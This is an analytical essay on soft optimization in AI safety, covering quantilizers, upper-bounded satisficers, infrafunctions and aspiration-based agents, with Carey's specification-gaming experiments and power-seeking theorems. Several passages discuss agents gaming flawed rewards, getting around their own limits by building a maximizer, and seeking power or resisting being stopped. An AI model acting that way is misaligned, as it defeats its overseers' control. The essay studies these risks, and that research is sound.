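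Quantilizing each choice separately is acceptable if the costs of different choices simply add up, because the total then stays within 1/q times the base total. Taylor warned that this assumption can be dangerous. In Taylor's example, a trading AI buys or sells one share every minute, with a base distribution that makes both equally likely. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. No single trade can become more than twice as likely as it was, yet a particular series of trades could be the code of a hostile AI. Taylor didn't expect independent quantilizing to produce that series, but assuming that costs are additive would not rule it out.

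Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, extended quantilizing to sequential decisions, in which each action changes the situation the agent faces next. Kosoy's agent has a reference policy σ in place of a base distribution, and the hidden cost depends on which states of the world it passes through. Let Z(s) be the share of time a policy spends in state s, with later times counting for less. The agent chooses the policy π that maximizes:

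expected reward − η · max over s of [ Zπ(s) / Zσ(s) ]

The number η sets how heavily possible hidden harms count. The ratio measures how much more time the agent spends in a state than the reference policy would, and the penalty depends on the state where this ratio is largest. If one of the states is "a maximizer is running" and the reference policy almost never leads there, a policy that often does will score very poorly.

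Kosoy proved that such a policy always exists and that, with a standard discount on the future, it can depend only on the current state. A computer can find it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so this kind of quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimizing. But the proofs assume a finite world that the agent already understands. In the trading example, the agent's model would have to include the computer that records the trades.

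*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Everitt and colleagues, describes another version for problems with many steps. Their agent wanders at random until it has visited every state, then picks one at random from those where the observed reward met a threshold, goes there and stays. They prove a limit on how much it loses when some observed rewards are false. This requires a world in which the agent can try everything and recover, but it couldn't recover after releasing a powerful maximizer.

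### Where the base distribution comes from

The base distribution limits how safe and how capable a quantilizer can be. A uniform distribution over actions is a poor choice. A coffee-making robot that sent random signals to its motors would almost always twitch on the floor, so q would have to be tiny for the robot to make any coffee, and the limit on expected harm would then be useless. A uniform distribution also doesn't remove the motive to gain power, since *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers that use one in its analysis.

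Human behaviour is the more natural source. Suppose people operate the robot by remote control and succeed half the time. A 0.25-quantilizer trained on their behaviour would choose from the best quarter of what they do, and should almost always succeed. People can't rewrite themselves as maximizers, so the data wouldn't include that action. But they can build AI systems, and a model of skilled programmers might give a substantial probability to building one.

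In practice, the agent would use a learned model of human behaviour, and quantilizing magnifies the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly gives a disastrous action a probability of one in 10,000, a 0.01-quantilizer may take it 1% of the time. Testing for such mistakes is hard because estimating how often the model does something terrible requires a great many trials, some of which could be disastrous.

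Taylor also pointed out that small, ordinary actions can have enormous long-run consequences, some good and some bad, which may cancel out on average. Suppose half of all ordinary actions do 1,000 units of hidden good and half do 1,000 units of hidden harm. The base distribution is harmless on average, but a 0.5-quantilizer could end up choosing only from the harmful half. The limit on expected harm still holds, since expected harm only doubles from 500 to 1,000, but the benefits that offset it are gone.

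### Good outcomes that are improbable by default

The cap that makes a quantilizer unlikely to build a maximizer also limits useful actions that few people would take. If the base distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a cure for a disease, a 0.01-quantilizer has at most a one-in-10,000 chance. Arbital raises this as a long-run worry, because a quantilizer's policies would fall short of good futures if those futures are very improbable by default.

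This fault matters less in an AI that performs limited tasks, because it may only need to do somewhat better than a person. Taylor also suggested "targeted-impact" quantilization, which keeps the agent's impact low in one specified domain but allows more elsewhere. Taylor asked whether a quantilizer could do anything as demanding as stopping other people's dangerous AI projects, and this is still unclear.

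### The bits-of-output argument

One critic argued that quantilizing adds nothing to the older idea of letting a powerful AI send only a very short message. The critic claimed that a quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect maximizer whose output is limited to log₂(1/q) bits, give or take a constant. That is about 7 bits for q = 0.01 and about 20 bits for q of one in a million.

The argument runs in both directions:

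- If a strategy can be written in n bits, roughly one in 2ⁿ random strategies will amount to it. A quantilizer with q a little below 2⁻ⁿ will therefore do at least as well as the best n-bit strategy.
- In a numbered list of random strategies, one of the first 2ⁿ or so will probably be in the top 2⁻ⁿ. Its number takes about n bits to write, so a maximizer with that much output can match the quantilizer by naming it.

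The critic judged quantilizers a failure because MIRI's researchers had already considered restricting an AI's output as a safeguard and were not satisfied with it.

The first half of the argument depends on the base distribution being something like random computer code, in which any short program has a fair chance of appearing. One reply to the critic noted that a 0.25-quantilizer over human behaviour is equivalent to a human imitator plus a superintelligence that sends it two bits. Two bits are enough to pick out one of four things that a person might have done anyway, but not to describe a plan for taking over the world.

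I think the reply succeeds for a human base distribution.

Picking the best of 100 plans drawn from human behaviour also makes no plan more than 100 times as likely as before, because a plan has to be drawn before it can be picked. The equivalence therefore fairly describes how little a quantilizer optimizes, and the safety comes from the human plans.

### When quantilizing helps

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when quantilizing gives a better guarantee than imitating people or optimizing outright. Carey splits true performance into an explicit reward, which the agent can see, and an implicit reward, which it can't. Human demonstrations serve as the base distribution, and their average implicit reward is at least −k. The best strategy depends on how wrong the explicit reward can be about a single action:

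- If actions can be much worse than they look but not much better, quantilizing gives the best guarantee.
- If actions can be much better than they look, but worse by no more than a fixed amount, either optimizing or imitating gives the best guarantee, depending on the numbers.
- If actions can be much better or much worse than they look, only imitating gives any guarantee.

The last case, Taylor's problem of large consequences that cancel out, is probably the realistic one for an AI that acts freely in the world, so the argument for quantilizing is stronger for narrow tasks. Carey also shows that adding a reward for imitation to the explicit reward is no substitute for quantilizing. An agent that maximizes the sum tends to settle on one action. If there is a continuous range of actions, that exact action has zero probability under the distribution of demonstrations, so its hidden harm could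 be unlimited.

Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. One rewarded a car in a valley for being far to the right, although the aim was to reach the finish quickly. Another rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, although the aim was to travel. The third was a pinball game in which players could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designers didn't want. For each task, the quantilizers used the flawed reward to rank between 380 and 3,835 human attempts, then learned to imitate the best of them.

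Agents that simply optimized the flawed reward exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them. Compared with plain imitation, a 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better in the hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse with the car and in pinball. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore too strong. The theory's guarantee covered only pinball, and Carey notes that it did not strictly apply to the programs because they saw only a sample of human behaviour and copied it imperfectly. None of the tasks let an agent build a successor.

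*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a similar compromise in language models, a rule that falls between sampling an ordinary answer and taking the highest-scoring one. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies such a rule to models that control robots, spreading the choice over several of 75 candidate actions in case the top score is a mistake. The rule gave modest protection, and no single setting was best for both safety and task performance under every kind of scoring error.

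## Later proposals based on target ranges, worst-case scores and aspirations

A quantilizer rarely builds a maximizer if the base distribution makes that unlikely, but it could still raise its expected utility if it stopped quantilizing. Later proposals change what counts as success for the agent to remove this incentive.

### A satisficer with an upper limit

In *not all non maximisers become maximisers*, Armstrong gives a satisficer an upper bound as well as a lower one. If the car-painting AI has to keep its expected utility between 0.8 and 0.9, it may accept a plan with an 85% chance of a pink car but not one with a 99% chance. It therefore can't simply turn itself into a maximizer.

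The companion post *Agents that don't become maximisers* explains why the upper bound matters. An ordinary satisficer's rule always allows maximizing, but an upper bound rules out plans with too much expected utility.

If nothing is uncertain, the agent can still become a maximizer of a different utility function, which gives 1 to outcomes inside the range and 0 to all others. Uncertainty changes this. In one of Armstrong's examples, the agent sees two random numbers between 0 and 1 and chooses which to receive as utility. Choosing at random averages 1/2, and always taking the larger averages 2/3. If the range is a narrow band around 2/3, the agent has to maximize. But it could also take the larger number only when both are above 1/2, and otherwise choose at random:

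¼ × 5/6 + ½ × ½ + ¼ × ¼ = 25/48

Armstrong gives 19/48, which must be a mistake, because this policy does at least as well as choosing at random. An agent with a narrow target range around 25/48 could follow this policy, although no natural utility function would lead a maximizer to follow it.

The companion post describes a stranger case, in which three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. The agent wants an expected utility between 4 and 6, but one action is removed at random before it chooses. An agent that prefers 0 to 5, 5 to 10 and 10 to 0 gets an expected utility of exactly 5, although its preferences are circular. Every fixed ranking of the actions gives an expected utility outside the range.

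This agent can avoid the circle by waiting to see which action disappears, then taking the action worth 5 if it's still available and otherwise tossing a coin between 0 and 10. But if the actions are worth 0, 4 and 11 and the 11 disappears, it can't get above 4. The circular policy still averages 5, so the agent has a reason to rewrite itself before it learns which action is gone. It avoids becoming a maximizer, but it doesn't keep its own rule. One participant in the discussion called the design highly unstable.

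An agent that can't rewrite itself may also prefer to avoid information. If the AI thinks there is an 85% chance that the car is pink, looking at the car would move its estimate to 0 or 1, both of which are outside its range. If it could first rewrite itself to ignore what it sees, it would lose nothing by looking.

The upper bound doesn't prevent the agent from building a maximizer either. It could build one with 85% probability and otherwise do nothing, which would give an expected utility of about 0.85. The companion post identifies this kind of mixture of an extreme policy and a useless one as the design's main failure. Armstrong presents the agent as a curiosity and doesn't claim it is useful.

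### Worst-case scores

An infrafunction replaces the single utility function with a set of candidates and scores a plan by its lowest expected utility under any of them. Suppose an AI doesn't know whether its user wants a pink car or a blue one. One candidate function gives 1 for pink and 0 for blue, and the other does the reverse. Painting the car either color scores 0 in the worst case, while tossing a fair coin to choose the color scores 0.5. The AI therefore prefers the coin toss and has no reason to rewrite itself to always paint cars pink.

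Quantilizing follows from one particular set of candidates. Suppose the agent has a utility function U that may contain errors, and knows only that the average size of the errors over the base distribution is at most ε. The candidates are all the utility functions that fit this description. If the agent takes action a with probability Q(a), and B(a) is its base probability, the worst-case score is:

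Σ Q(a) · EU(a) − ε · max over a of [ Q(a) / B(a) ]

The second term is the most harm that the errors can do. An error on a rare action adds little to the average, so it can be very large without exceeding the limit. In the worst case, the whole error is therefore on the action whose probability the agent has multiplied the most. Taylor showed that quantilizing is the best policy under any given cap on that multiple, so the agent quantilizes, with a q that depends on ε.

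With ε = 0.01, the earlier car-painting plans score as follows:

| Policy | Expected utility | Largest multiple of a base probability | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always seize the paint factory | 0.9999 | 1,000 | −9.0 |
| Always pay the body shop | 0.97 | 25 | 0.72 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 0.96 | 10 | 0.86 |
| Copy the base distribution | 0.70 | 1 | 0.69 |

Measuring the error differently leads to other rules. If the limit applies to the root mean square of the errors, the agent still uses a cut-off, but it scales each action's base probability in proportion to how far the action exceeds the cut-off. If the limit applies to the largest single error, the agent maximizes over the actions that the base distribution allows, so quantilizing and maximizing are two ends of one family of rules.

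Jeremy Gillen's related work on soft optimization also derives the strength of optimization from theory instead of having designers pick q by hand. In this approach, the harm from exploiting errors in the agent's goal should stay roughly constant as the goal becomes more accurate and the agent optimizes harder. One commenter pointed out that the harm would not be zero, and that developers would always be tempted to allow slightly more optimization than the theory-derived level.

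### Whether infrafunctions earn their stability

The case for reflective stability depends on a theorem that an agent can never do better, judged from the start, by adopting a different goal if it updates its infrafunction correctly as events unfold.

The correct update is unusual because it depends on things that didn't happen. Suppose a coin toss decides which paints are in stock: only pink on heads, both pink and blue on tails. The best plan is to paint the car blue on tails, which gives each candidate function an expected utility of 0.5. An agent that saw tails and started afresh would toss another coin to choose the color. That would lower the expected utility of the function that favors blue, and therefore the worst-case score, from 0.5 to 0.25. To avoid this, the agent has to remember how well each function would have done on heads.

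The commenter who argued that ordinary quantilizers are stable when the average error is small also criticized this theorem. The theorem shows that the agent will keep its infrafunction whatever it observes, but the commenter wanted an assurance that the agent will almost never get around its own safeguard, for instance by building an optimizer that doesn't randomize. According to the commenter, any such assurance comes from the assumption that ε is small, which an ordinary quantilizer could rely on too.

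The criticism seems right. Suppose building a maximizer has a base probability of 10% and an expected utility of 0.9999. Building it with certainty would have a worst-case score of 0.9999 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.90, which is better than the quantilizer's 0.86. So the agent would give this action a large probability, which is safe only if ε is actually as small as 0.01.

The same commenter thought infrafunctions could still help. Designers could draw simple, cautious boundaries around familiar situations and make the worst-case score much lower outside them. If the agent treated its successors' actions like its own, it could work out that a particular optimizer would cross a boundary and decide not to build it. But an agent that cared about the whole course of events would also have a reason to stop people from creating unfamiliar situations.

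### Aiming for an expected value

In the SatisfIA project, Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and colleagues design agents that have "aspirations" instead of a utility function to maximize. Aspirations are constraints on what should happen. In the simplest version, the agent tries to make the expected total of some measurement equal to a target. The measurement could be a number of apples or the temperature of the planet, and more of it isn't necessarily better.

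Suppose one action yields 2, another yields 10 and the aspiration is 5. The agent takes the larger action with probability:

(5 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 3/8

It takes the smaller action with probability 5/8, so the average is 5. A satisficer with a threshold of 5 could take the larger action every time.

An agent can meet its target on average and still be unsafe. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* gives the example of an AI that has to restore the Earth's pre-industrial temperature. It could meet the target on average by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The paper's algorithm therefore lets the agent choose moderate actions and adjust its aspiration after each one.

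In a worked example, an agent wants 2.5 apples on average. If it takes public transport, it has a two-thirds chance of reaching the market, where it can buy three or six apples. Its expected total after choosing transport can be anywhere from 2 to 4, and 2.5 is a quarter of the way up that interval. If it reaches the market, it sets its new aspiration a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, at 3.75. If it doesn't, it gets nothing. The average comes out right:

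⅔ × 3.75 + ⅓ × 0 = 2.5

The team proves that this always works if the original aspiration is achievable and the agent's model of the world is correct.

### Several measurements at once

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, extend the method to several measurements. An aspiration might be to buy ten oranges or apples in total for at most €1 each. The acceptable combinations of oranges, apples and cost form a region, and the agent has to keep its expected totals inside it. It proceeds as follows:

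1. Before acting, it finds a few reference policies whose expected results surround a point in the target region. With two measurements, it needs three policies, whose results form a triangle.
2. At each step, it picks one candidate action freely, along with others that can pull the results back in each direction.
3. For each candidate, it shifts the target region, and shrinks it if necessary, until it fits what the agent can still achieve after that action.
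4. It sets the candidates' probabilities so that the shifted regions average out inside the original one, with as much probability as possible on the free choice.
5. It acts, sees what happens and carries the adjusted region into the next step.

The computing time at each step grows only polynomially with the number of measurements. Dima and colleagues couldn't prove a limit on the time needed to find the reference policies, but in their simulations the number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to the number of measurements. The method assumes a finite world in which the agent never returns to an earlier state.

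Shrinking the target also means that an agent that starts out wanting "at least 5" may later have a target that stops short of the maximum, so it avoids maximizing in more situations than an ordinary satisficer would.

The agent could use its free choice in the second step to act more safely. It could prefer actions that resemble those of a default policy, such as one learned from people. It could also avoid positions from which it could throw the world into disorder. Dima and colleagues suggest using these criteria to weight a random choice rather than maximizing or minimizing any of them.

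None of this guarantees that the agent won't build a maximizer. If the action worth 10 in the earlier example is to build one, the agent takes it with probability 3/8. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* acknowledges that an agent might "outsource" maximization and puts the problem outside the project's scope. The safety criteria might make such an action less likely, but they are heuristics, and the theorems about meeting aspirations don't depend on them.

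### Whether every coherent agent is a maximizer

A common objection to this approach is that an agent with coherent preferences always maximizes something. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain consistency axioms acts to maximize the expected value of some utility function. An agent that violates the axioms may accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Critics therefore argue that asking what an aspiration-based agent maximizes is more useful than claiming that it doesn't maximize.

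Heitzig replies that being able to describe a program as a maximizer doesn't show that it works by maximizing. For any program, someone can invent a function that gives 1 to whatever the program does and 0 to everything else. The program then "maximizes" that function without ever having searched for a maximum. The SatisfIA team counts an agent as a maximizer only if its algorithm takes a function and looks for the action that maximizes the function's expected value. Heitzig also doubts that inconsistent preferences lead to ruin, since an agent needn't act on them mechanically every time someone offers a trade.

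The reply is convincing about how the agent works. The 5/8 to 3/8 mixture also shows that the theorem doesn't apply directly. The agent accepts the mixture but rejects both actions in it. No ordinary utility function over outcomes can explain this, because a mixture's expected utility can't be higher than that of the best action in it. But this means the agent violates the axioms, so its designers still have to show that it has no incentive to rewrite itself to remove the inconsistency.

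Another critic thought the real danger was conflicting goals rather than maximization. An AI with the goal of making only a few trillion paperclips might still fight anyone who could stop it. Heitzig agreed that conflicting goals are a serious problem and said that an AI should refuse such a task. The team also sets the desired probability of success well below 100%, so that pursuing an aspiration doesn't become an attempt to maximize the chance of success.

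### Power-seeking without maximizing

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, and Prasad Tadepalli raise a more general doubt. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, they prove that, for most goals, satisficers and some quantilizers favor options that keep more outcomes within reach. Turner and others had already proved this for maximizers.

In one example based on the video game Pac-Man, the player can die at once, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, and a maximizer survives under four of them. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 is certain to survive under two of the six and has an even chance of surviving under the other four, so death is never more likely than survival.

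The general proof is a counting argument. Suppose surviving offers n outcomes for every one that dying offers. Swapping the values of the outcomes then turns any utility function that leads the agent to die into n different ones that lead it to survive. The result covers every rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options, including a satisficer with two bounds that picks at random among the options inside its range.

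The assumptions matter a great deal:

- The agent chooses among final outcomes. A player that pressed buttons at random would soon die, but one that picked a random final outcome and steered towards it would usually have to survive first.
- Swapping outcomes must leave the agent with the same set of options, and real environments are rarely so symmetrical.
- The count treats every rearrangement of the utilities alike, although designers choose goals deliberately.
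- The quantilizer's base distribution is uniform. A distribution based on human behaviour favors ordinary actions whatever the utility function, so the proof doesn't cover it.

Heitzig doubts that the argument applies to aspiration-based agents, because they can also choose actions by safety criteria. This reply is fair for agents that use such criteria, but not for those that consider only expected totals.

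In a post presenting *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power*, Turner says that the earlier work on maximizers wrongly treated reward as what a trained agent tries to obtain, and that this paper makes the same mistake to a lesser degree. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also stresses that the theorems describe tendencies across many possible goals and don't establish what any particular agent will do.

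In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) goes further and argues that the leading theorems don't support fears of catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but that doesn't mean Thorstad would rob a bank, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. To support those fears, the theorems would have to show that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

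This objection is weaker for an agent whose only goal is a pink car, since it has no other values to restrain it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a limited version of the original idea, arguing that power is useful for a wide range of goals and that its usefulness is a better guide to behaviour when an agent has a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

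### The cost in performance

In 2025, Google DeepMind judged that limiting the amount of optimization reduces performance too much to be practical. A developer who wants the most capable system has little reason to use a rule designed to pass over the highest-scoring plans.

How much performance an agent loses by not maximizing depends on how accurate its scores are. In Carey's experiments, quantilizers did better at the intended tasks than agents that fully optimized the flawed rewards. Heitzig makes the same point about aspirations, arguing that the policy that is best for people is usually not the one that maximizes an imperfect measure of their welfare. If the measure is accurate, however, an agent that doesn't maximize it does perform worse.

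There is little evidence so far from trained aspiration-based agents. *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, which came out of a two-month internship that Heitzig supervised, adapted two standard learning algorithms to aim for a target reward. The agents showed promise in simple problems where they repeatedly chose among a few options with uncertain rewards, but fell short in more complex settings.
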